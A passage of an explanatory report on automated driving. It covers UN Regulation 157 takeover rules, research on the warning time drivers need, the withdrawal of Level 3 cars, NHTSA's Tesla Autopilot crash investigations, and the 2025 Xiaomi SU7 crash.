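The car must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the automation operates. An approved car would therefore have to be able to stop without the driver's help for the hazard in the 2013 BMW experiment. Drivers travelling at 120 km/h were 167 m from the crashed vehicles when they had five seconds left, and braking from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 111 m.

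If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary and may swerve, but it may leave its lane only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough. The driver may be unable to switch the automation off until the danger has passed. The car may weaken or ignore the driver's steering or braking if it detects that the input would cause a collision, which could stop a startled driver from swerving into another car.

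The regulation does not require the car to avoid every collision. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across the road in plain view, but at higher speeds it only has to try to reduce the risk. Even if it can't avoid a collision, it must not switch itself off and leave the driver to handle the crash.

A Level 3 driver is therefore not supposed to be the last defence against a sudden obstacle. Most simulator experiments use short time budgets, which makes them less relevant to approved cars, but they still show what might happen if the sensors missed something or a driver grabbed the wheel while the car was braking.

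### Checking that the driver is available

The car must make a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver can respond, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the driver doesn't react, the car must make a takeover request within 15 seconds.

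If a driver shows both signs and then falls asleep, the car could take 30 seconds to detect this, warn the driver for 15 seconds and wait another ten seconds after the takeover request, and still comply with the regulation. It would have driven for 55 seconds with the driver asleep, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. A good camera could detect closed eyes much sooner, and the car may treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

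The delay itself is not very dangerous while the automation is working. The greater danger is that a driver woken by the warning may steer badly for minutes. If that driver takes the wheel and looks at the road, the car could treat them as attentive, because the regulation requires it to check where drivers are looking but not whether they have fully woken up.

### From traffic jams to 130 km/h

The original regulation limited the automation to 60 km/h, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. In June 2022, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The amendment took effect in January 2023.

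Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Drivers in a slow-moving jam have time to react to a car that stops in its lane, but on an open motorway vehicles may approach it at 130 km/h, so it is much safer on the hard shoulder.

But the car only has to be able to change lanes, and it may do so only if this reduces the risk. If the next lane is full or a sensor has failed, it may have to stop in its own lane. The increase to 130 km/h makes drivers' responses more important, because the consequences of not responding can be worse.

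### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is longer than most experiments have given drivers. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues list 11 studies and the time budget each suggests. Only four tested ten seconds or more: Melcher and colleagues (2015), Wan and Wu (2018), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024).

| Experiment | Time budgets tested | Speed | Takeover time | Suggested budget |
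|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melcher and colleagues | 10 s | 100 km/h | 1.4–6.7 s (median 3.5 s) | 10 s |
| Wan and Wu | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 s | – | About 2–3 s | 10 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8 and 10 s | 64 km/h | Means of 2.1–2.6 s | At least 8 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 60 km/h | Means of 2.1–3.5 s | 15 s |

The slowest driver in Melcher and colleagues' experiment responded after 6.7 seconds, with 3.3 seconds left. Stopping in the remaining distance would take a deceleration of 4.2 m/s² at 100 km/h, which is firm but manageable, and 5.5 m/s² at 130 km/h. The experiment suggests that ten seconds is workable, but it tested no other lead time, so it can't show whether eight seconds would have worked as well or 15 seconds would have worked better.

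Wan and Wu's experiment is more informative because it covered a wide range of time budgets. Longer budgets made takeovers steadier and reduced accidents, but very long ones brought no significant further improvement. They were looking for a budget that was both safe and efficient, and found ten seconds acceptable, so the figure is a compromise rather than a threshold below which takeovers become dangerous.

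The 11 studies suggest budgets of five to 15 seconds. This range depends as much on which budgets researchers chose to test as on how long drivers need. Nine of the studies compared several budgets, and six of those nine recommended the longest one they tested. In five of those six, the longest was eight seconds or less. If a study compares four seconds with seven and recommends seven, a regulator can't use it to judge whether ten is enough.

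The road and simulator experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for almost everyone who is awake to switch off the automation, but that many drivers need longer to understand what is happening around them. Ten seconds is far too short for someone who has been asleep.

### Can a warning come too early?

A longer warning might help when ten seconds is too short, but Liang and colleagues argue that it could also do harm. They propose that takeovers improve as warning time increases, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. A driver who sees no reason for the request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, or return to the phone. Early requests also waste automated driving time.

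The evidence for this decline is weak. Liang's team drew the curve from the literature as a hypothesis and did not fit it to measurements. The curve also combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and the team expects safety itself to remain high after the peak. The concern about false alarms comes from Huang and Pitts (2022), who compared budgets of only four and seven seconds, so they did not test a long warning.

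Some experiments show that drivers use extra time badly. J. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that drivers given two warnings paid more attention to their non-driving task when the warnings were nine seconds apart rather than seven. The drivers given 18 seconds on the Volvo test track also looked away for longer, but they swerved less sharply, so the longer warning helped them overall.

Older drivers may welcome even more time. In an experiment by Yin and Pan (2020), described in the review, they preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. This counts against the idea that long warnings are generally unpleasant, but it doesn't show that people drive better after them.

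Fear of long warnings is therefore a poor reason to keep the time budget at ten seconds when the car can predict an event well in advance. A gentle announcement a minute before the motorway exit, followed by an urgent request nearer to it, would give drivers time to finish what they are doing and still make clear when they have to act.

### Fitting the time to the driver

A car could instead estimate how long its driver will need and time the request accordingly. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time, to leave time for the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input.

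Their evidence apparently comes from the same Delft simulator drives that Liang's team had used to compare situation awareness with spare capacity. The car travelled at 100 km/h, drivers always had a seven-second budget, and nobody crashed. Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds braked more gently, felt less at risk and were more satisfied than those with shorter buffers.

This does not show that a buffer of five to six seconds is best. Because the time budget was fixed, a driver had a six-second buffer only if they responded after one second. The drivers with long buffers were those who responded quickly, and they may also have been more skilful or have faced easier traffic. The experiment could not test buffers of eight or ten seconds, so it can't show that the benefit levels off at five. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds,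 and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

After each takeover, the Delft drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and the slower they had been, the more they wanted. The researchers summarised the answers in an equation, where T is the median takeover time of a group of drivers in seconds:

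Preferred time budget = 0.86 T + 6.14

According to this equation, drivers who take 4.5 seconds to respond would like a budget of ten seconds. Slower drivers would like more.

The proposed rule adds 6.35 seconds to a driver's predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver with a predicted time of two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one with five would get 10.30. Oddly, because the added time drops abruptly above three seconds, a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get 8.40 seconds, almost a second less than one with a predicted time of 3.0.

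Liang and colleagues found that the rule came closer than the fixed seven seconds to what drivers had asked for, reducing the average error by 13 percent. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might also have done better. No driver experienced an adaptive budget, so nobody yet knows whether it would make takeovers safer.

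Takeover time is also difficult to predict. In Liang's other analysis of the Delft drives, the typical error was more than a second, and the drivers who most need extra time are the hardest to predict. The regulation already limits how a manufacturer could use such a prediction. Before a planned event, a car can give a slow driver more time than the minimum, but it can't give a fast driver less, such as 8.35 seconds. In an emergency there is no extra time to give, and Liang's team intends its rule for less urgent takeovers.

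### The first cars on sale

Honda was the first manufacturer to supply a Level 3 car to customers. In March 2021, it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan. Their Traffic Jam Pilot system drove the car in congestion on expressways at up to about 50 km/h. Drivers could watch television or use the navigation screen, but had to take over when asked. If they kept ignoring the request, the car slowed down and stopped.

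Mercedes-Benz followed in 2022 with Drive Pilot for the S-Class and the electric EQS. At first, it worked at up to 60 km/h on German motorways, and the company later raised the limit there to 95 km/h. Mercedes gives drivers ten seconds to respond, according to Liang and colleagues. At 95 km/h, the car covers 264 m in that time.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 became available in the 7 Series in March 2024, only in Germany and for €6,000. It also worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways, including at night, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023). In another press release, BMW Group told drivers to be ready to resume control "within a few seconds", for example at roadworks. That is stricter than the regulation's ten seconds, and sensible, since the car may already be close to the roadworks when it detects them.

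### Why Mercedes and BMW stopped

Both German manufacturers withdrew these systems from their new models in 2026. *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech* (McDee, 2026) reported in January that Mercedes had left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 when it updated the 7 Series in the spring, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Stellantis had already shelved its system, AutoDrive, in 2025.

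The reported reasons for abandoning Level 3 were mainly commercial. The technology was expensive and worked in few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). An analysis by S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not yet enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed. The analysis adds that the systems often switched off and disappointed customers.

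Bazilinskyy and colleagues list bad weather, roadworks, tunnels, merging lanes and darkness as conditions that can end automated driving. The main reason to pay for Level 3 is to be able to write an email or watch a film, but drivers can't settle down to either if the car keeps issuing takeover requests. A manufacturer can reduce the number of requests only by making the car handle more situations, which raises its cost.

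TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) goes further and argues that BMW had managed the handover problem rather than solved it. This is an analyst's opinion, and BMW did not give poor takeovers by its customers as a reason for the withdrawal. The withdrawal is good evidence that few people wanted to buy Level 3 in its early form, but it is not evidence that the takeovers were unsafe.

Mercedes is now concentrating on a Level 2 system that can follow a route through a city. After a test drive, Bierenkoven reported in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that the company planned to offer it to selected owners in California from December 2026 and in the rest of the United States from spring 2027. This system does more than Drive Pilot did, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The new S-Class can also serve as the basis for Level 4 robotaxis,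 which would have no driver to take over.

### New rules in Geneva and Beijing

While manufacturers were withdrawing their Level 3 cars, governments agreed on much broader rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general. The rules come in two parallel texts because the countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan developed together. The other is a UN Regulation under the same treaty as Regulation 157.

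The new UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

It relies less than Regulation 157 does on fixed tests and more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer has to argue with evidence that the system is safe, and on monitoring cars after they go on sale, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs. To justify its time budget, a manufacturer will need to know how its slowest customers respond, and an average from a simulator will not be enough.

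China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025 for trials on designated roads. One, from Changan, may drive itself in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other, from Arcfox, may do so in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4, separate from its rules on Level 2 systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the standard will set requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse. The text was complete and awaiting approval by late June 2026, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) on the state-run website China.org.cn.

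### Let the car stop, or skip Level 3?

Regulation 157 rests on the idea that slow takeovers are acceptable if the car can stop without the driver. This handles the slowest drivers well, because no realistic time budget can cover someone who has fainted or who needs 25 seconds to find a button. The argument is convincing in a traffic jam at 60 km/h, but at 130 km/h it depends on how often the car can reach the hard shoulder.

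However, stopping the car does not protect against drivers who respond too soon. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds and changes lanes without looking has met the ten-second deadline, so the minimal risk manoeuvre never begins. The remaining protection comes from emergency braking and any lane-change warning the car has.

Critics of Level 3 conclude that manufacturers should not rely on a distracted person. If a car can detect an obstacle, brake for it and pull over, the driver adds little in an emergency and may make things worse. De Winter and colleagues questioned whether the driver is needed when a car can recognise obstacles far ahead. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers plan to move straight to Level 4. They also cite a hazard analysis by Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), which identified 87 potentially unsafe control actions in an automated lane keeping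 system. The causes included software faults, limited sensors and drivers who relied on the system too much.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Regulation 157 already makes the car responsible for emergencies, so the driver mostly has to continue the journey when the automation reaches its limits. A person can do that safely with enough notice, and if they don't respond, the car stops. The strongest objection applies to fast roads, where the car may request a takeover at short notice and may have nowhere safe to stop.

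Skipping Level 3 can mean relying on the driver even more, because until Level 4 cars are on sale, the alternative that Mercedes and BMW offer is a more capable Level 2 system. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, 28 percent of supervising drivers hit the obstacle. A manufacturer that gives up Level 3 because people respond unreliably to takeover requests, and then sells a car in which they must step in without a request, has given drivers a harder task.

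Records from Level 3 cars could help settle the argument. Regulation 157 requires each car to store every takeover request and its cause, how the driver took over, and any minimal risk manoeuvre. The recorded times are accurate only to about a second, which is too coarse to compare warning tones but precise enough to count how many drivers fail to respond within ten seconds. These records will accumulate slowly because few of the cars have been sold and the main models have been withdrawn.

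## Less than one second: Tesla Autopilot crashes investigated by the US regulator

Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show what can happen on real roads when a car meets something it can't handle and the driver supervising it doesn't act. Because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, the driver must watch the road throughout, so these crashes aren't evidence of how people respond to a Level 3 takeover request.

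The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles attending earlier crashes. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about 830,000 cars.

### Sixteen crashes into stopped vehicles

NHTSA's upgrade document, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), covers 16 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an emergency or road-maintenance vehicle. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Collision warnings came on just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half.

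NHTSA started with 11 crashes, dropped one because the parked vehicle had been out of traffic with no lights on, and added six that it learned of later. NHTSA chose the crashes by what the cars had hit, so they can't show how often Autopilot fails at such scenes. It published only the average time between disengagement and impact, so Autopilot may have switched off two seconds before some crashes and stayed on until impact in others.

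Most of the drivers had time to act. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. None of the drivers in the 11 crashes with detailed data tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before impact.

Yet the cars had detected all 11 drivers' hands on the wheel. Nine drivers got no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those got none at all during the whole stretch of Autopilot use. The drivers had apparently met the requirements of the car's monitoring system. A hand on the wheel doesn't show that the driver is watching the road. Even watching may not always be enough, since some of the Volvo test-track drivers looked straight at the obstacle and still hit it.

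### How NHTSA arrived at 54 and 82 percent

NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 with a much larger analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators studied video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for the earlier crashes, but relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for the later ones, with video and logs for only some of them.

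| How NHTSA classified the crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 |
| Car lost its grip on the road | 53 | 92 |
| Driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 55 | 56 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 |
| Excluded: cause unclear | 66 | 65 |
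| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 |
| Other | – | 37 |
| **Total** | **446** | **510** |

The 211 frontal crashes were the deadliest group, with 14 deaths. For 109 of the 143 earlier frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 crashes (54 percent), including 19 with more than ten seconds. The time was two to five seconds in another 42 crashes and less than two seconds in only eight.

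NHTSA also determined how drivers had responded in 135 incidents, which it reports together with the frontal crashes. Drivers braked less than one second before the crash or not at all in 82 percent of these incidents, and steered less than one second before the crash or not at all in 78 percent.

The 82 percent figure covers only drivers who crashed, because those who brake in time never enter the sample. Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a stationary fire engine that Autopilot has not recognised. If 990 brake in time and ten crash, eight of those ten without braking before the last second, then 80 percent of the drivers in the crash sample reacted too late, although 99 percent of all the drivers braked in time. The 82 percent figure therefore can't be compared with the 28 percent of drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment, which counted everyone who met the obstacle.

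The visibility times are better evidence because they show that many of the crashes were avoidable. At 120 km/h, a driver who sees a stationary vehicle five seconds ahead can wait 1.7 seconds before braking at 5 m/s² and still stop in time. The manual drivers in the BMW simulator needed 1.23 seconds on average. But the 54 percent figure covers only frontal crashes with enough data, after NHTSA had removed those it blamed on other vehicles.

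### What can end automated control so late

The driver, emergency braking or Autopilot itself can end automated control just before a crash. NHTSA did not publish which one did so in each of the 16 crashes.

A driver can switch off Autopilot's steering by pressing the brake or turning the wheel far enough. If a driver looks up and brakes half a second before impact, the log records a disengagement at that moment, even if the system would otherwise have stayed on.

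Drivers can also switch off the automatic steering by accident. In the 55 earlier crashes of this kind, the driver appears to have turned the wheel hard enough to cancel it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. The car then drifted out of its lane, and in 43 cases it crashed less than five seconds after the driver turned the wheel. NHTSA blames a combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and then switched its steering off, whereas the other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it automatically.

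Drivers can also override the automation by pressing the accelerator. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on, Fortune (2026) reported. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, said in a preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that the software was on but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. According to the report, the car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

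The car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. The recovered data confirmed what Tesla had said four days after the crash, and prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, according to Covering Katy News. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal.

The car's emergency braking activated in about half of the 16 crashes, so it may explain some of the late disengagements. In those cases, Autopilot would have disengaged because another system in the car had started to brake, so the car would not have left everything to the driver.

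In one of the 16 crashes, a Tesla Model X hit a stationary police car at 54 mph (87 km/h) in Montgomery County, Texas, in February 2021. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Autopilot Crash*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Autopilot did not detect the police car until it was 37 yards (34 m) away, 2.5 seconds before impact. Autopilot tried to stop the car, then disengaged.

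The distance and the time don't match, because a car at 54 mph covers 34 m in 1.4 seconds. Stopping from that speed within 34 m takes a deceleration of 8.6 m/s², close to the limit for tyres on a dry road, while 2.5 seconds would leave 60 m and require only 4.8 m/s². Either way, Autopilot recognised the obstacle very late. According to InsideEVs, at least six vehicles were at the scene, many with flashing lights, and experts told the *Journal* that the lights may have blurred the camera image.

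Police said the driver was drunk. Over 34 minutes, the car issued 150 reminders to hold the wheel, and the driver complied each time, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Alerted Driver 150 Times To Take The Wheel*. The driver thus kept satisfying the monitoring system while unfit to drive.

### Why nobody can take over in the last second

At 120 km/h, a car is 33 m from the obstacle one second before impact. Stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of 16.7 m/s², about twice what tyres can manage on a dry road. By then, neither a person nor a computer could prevent the crash by braking, though braking earlier would make the impact slightly less severe.

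A driver also needs part of that second to react. The fastest group in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues took 0.69 seconds on average. A driver who matched that and braked at 8 m/s² would hit the obstacle at about 111 km/h instead of 120. Swerving wouldn't work either, because moving the car two metres sideways in the remaining 0.3 seconds would require an acceleration of more than 40 m/s². Even with two seconds' notice, a third of the Stanford drivers who had no other task failed to get past the roadworks safely.

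A disengagement less than one second before impact is too late to serve as a takeover request, though a Level 2 driver shouldn't need one. A driver travelling at 120 km/h who sees a stationary vehicle eight seconds before reaching it could wait 4.7 seconds, then brake at 5 m/s² and still stop in time. These crashes became unavoidable because neither Autopilot nor the driver acted in that time.

The late disengagement was therefore probably a symptom rather than the cause in most of the frontal crashes. If Autopilot had not recognised the vehicle ahead, staying on for the last second would not have prevented the crash, and if it had only just recognised the vehicle, it was too late to stop. Staying on would have helped only if Autopilot was braking and stopped braking when it disengaged. NHTSA's published figures don't show how often that happened. UN Regulation 157 does not allow a Level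 3 car to switch off like this.

In the accidental steering overrides, by contrast, the disengagement was part of the cause, because it led the car to leave its lane. A driver who believes the car is still steering has no reason to correct its course. A clearer signal of the disengagement, or steering that resumes by itself, might have prevented some of these crashes, but neither would have helped a driver less than a second from hitting an unrecognised fire engine.

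### Does Autopilot switch off to escape blame?

NHTSA's figure of less than one second quickly led some people to suspect that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off just before impact so that the company could truthfully say it was not active when the car crashed. Futurism wrote in 2022 that the figure cast doubt on crash reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, liked to circulate, which supposedly cleared Autopilot.

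If Tesla follows its own rule, a crash still counts in its published statistics when Autopilot switches off one second before impact. In its impact report for 2020, Tesla said it counted any crash in which Autopilot had been deactivated within the five seconds before. It adopted the same window for the FSD statistics it began publishing in November 2025. Tesla said the window covers cases where the driver disengages or where "the system aborts on its own shortly before impact", as quoted in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*.

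Switching the automation off just before a crash would not keep the crash from the regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and keeps this window. It also counts failed or aborted attempts to switch the automation on. In May 2026 the agency asked for permission to continue collecting the reports for three more years, with the same window (Roach, 2026, *Supporting Statements Part A*).

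| | Tesla's FSD statistics | NHTSA's reporting order for Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation was on within | 5 seconds before the crash | 30 seconds before the crash |
| Crashes included | Those that set off an airbag or similar restraint | Those with a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck |
| Purpose | Crash rate per mile | Early notice of possible defects |

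Tesla also has little to gain legally from a last-second disengagement, because it holds the driver responsible at Level 2 whether or not Autopilot is on. Jalopnik reported that five police officers injured in the Montgomery County crash sued Tesla, which blamed the driver. In its 2022 and 2024 analyses, NHTSA criticised how Autopilot kept drivers engaged but did not accuse Tesla of timing disengagements to avoid blame. Late detection, emergency braking and last-second reactions by drivers are enough to explain the timing of the disengagements.

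This doesn't rule out a motive, since neither analysis was designed to look for one. A statement that Autopilot was "off at the time of impact" can mislead the public, whatever caused the disengagement. Anyone judging such a statement needs to know when the automation ended, what ended it and what the car was doing in the seconds before.

### What a five-second window misses

Tesla's five-second window is long enough to include the disengagements in the 16 crashes, but it can miss other crashes that the automation helped to cause. Of the 55 earlier crashes that followed an accidental steering override, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Up to 12 could therefore fall outside Tesla's window but inside NHTSA's.

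A driver who takes over in time to avoid one danger may also crash a little later. In the Leeds simulator, drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal object that dangerous behaviour by the automation can force a driver to disengage it shortly before a crash (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). A 30-second window includes more of these crashes. It also includes some unrelated to the automation, such as a crash at a junction 25 seconds after the driver switched it off to leave the motorway. The 30-second window is therefore more suitable for an agency looking for possible defects, which can investigate each report, than for a company calculating a crash rate.

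Missing crashes are probably a bigger problem for Tesla's statistics than the length of the window. A Tesla can report a crash automatically only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna still works. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of this way. Tesla also receives data mainly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag going off.

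Tesla's comparison with other cars is also weak. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman says Tesla compares FSD with an average US car that is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. The senators add that Tesla compared its airbag crashes with federal figures for tow-away crashes, which include many milder ones. Both choices make FSD look safer. Collision Repair Mag quotes Tesla's Autopilot figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it. These figures can't show that Autopilot prevents crashes unless drivers used similar roads with and without it.

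NHTSA's reports can't settle the matter either. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers don't have to disclose how many of their cars are on the road or how far they drive. A company whose cars send data automatically may also report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, so a high count for Tesla may partly reflect better reporting.

### The recall and the doubts about it

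NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update meant to keep drivers more engaged and make it clearer which functions were on. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99 percent, had received the remedy or needed none, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

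On the day NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

*NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that when NHTSA tested the cars with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This is stronger evidence of a weakness than the 20 crashes, because the distance the updated cars had driven is needed to tell whether crashes became rarer. NHTSA appears not to have published a final decision by early December 2026.

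Tesla and NHTSA disagree over who is responsible when a driver misuses a Level 2 system. Tesla argued in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* that critics were using cases of driver misuse to blame the system, and that customers are safer if they can choose when to use Autopilot. NHTSA holds that misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. The agency linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. It called Tesla an industry outlier because Autopilot monitored drivers weakly but let them use it very freely, and warned that the name "Autopilot" may lead people to trust the car too much.

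The courts have partly sided with the critics. Tesla's statement responded to reporting on a lawsuit over a Florida crash that killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, which the senators cite in their letter.

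By then NHTSA was also investigating FSD. In March 2026 it escalated an investigation of 3.2 million cars over concerns that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it, according to World Auto Forum's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. If the system fails to detect both an obstacle and the poor visibility obscuring it, the driver again gets no warning until very late.

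New crash reports keep arriving. Electrek found a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was "verified engaged" in a fatal crash at 104 mph (167 km/h) in Clute, Texas, in May 2026. No police statement or news report had mentioned this. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in the federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

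These reports are evidence that Tesla doesn't hide the use of its automation from the regulator, but the public can learn little from them. NHTSA counts a system as "engaged" if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the term doesn't establish that the system was driving at the moment of impact. The description of the crash might show whether it was, but NHTSA lets companies ask to keep it confidential, and the senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly does so.

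## Seconds from warning to impact: the Xiaomi SU7 crash of March 2025

In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed, the driver did little or nothing until the last second. Near Tongling in eastern China, the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 braked and steered about a second after the car's warning but still hit a concrete barrier at almost 100 km/h.

On the night of 29 March 2025, three students travelling to a recruitment exam died when their Xiaomi SU7 crashed on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway. The SU7 was the smartphone maker's first electric car. The students' car was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's system for steering, changing lanes and controlling speed on motorways. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road throughout.

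### What Xiaomi's log records

Three days later, Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces it line by line. These are the entries up to the crash.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assisted driving on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Request to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow down |
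| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over; wheel 22.06 degrees to the left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1.06 degrees to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call triggers |

Roadworks had closed the car's side of the expressway, and barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite side. Xiaomi estimates that the car hit the concrete at 97 km/h.

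The two early alerts reveal little about the driver's state at the end. TechNode infers that the driver's hands were off the wheel for an unknown part of the last eight minutes, but the log contains only one request to hold the wheel, more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning. According to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, such a request clears only when the driver grips the wheel firmly. The car then travelled almost 15 km before it warned of the obstacle. However, Xiaomi published only selected data, so the driver may have received other alerts in that time.

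### Two seconds, three or four?

Press accounts of the last moments differ. *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), on the Chinese-language news site Wenxuecity, gives two to four seconds between the warning and the impact. TechNode gives no more than three. KrASIA gives two seconds in one passage but in another puts the crash three seconds after the driver took over. These accounts are all based on the same log, so they aren't independent evidence.

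The log records times only to the whole second. If it drops the fractions, an event logged at 22:44:24 could have happened at any moment from then until just before 22:44:25. The driver may therefore have responded almost instantly or up to nearly two seconds after the warning, and the impact may have come one to five seconds after it.

The change in speed makes both extremes unlikely. The car slowed by 19 km/h, or 5.3 m/s. Losing that much in one second would require hard braking from the moment of the warning, at an average of 5.3 m/s². Over four seconds, the average would be only 1.3 m/s², which is very gentle for a driver pressing the brake. Two to three seconds fits best, but this is a rough estimate because the impact speed is also estimated.

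The newspaper article *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (现代快报, 2025) puts the car about 64 m from the obstacle at the time of the warning. The newspaper may have calculated this figure from the log rather than measured it independently, because a car travels 64 m in two seconds at 116 km/h. KrASIA's range of 60 to 130 m likewise corresponds to two to four seconds at that speed.

### Could the car have stopped?

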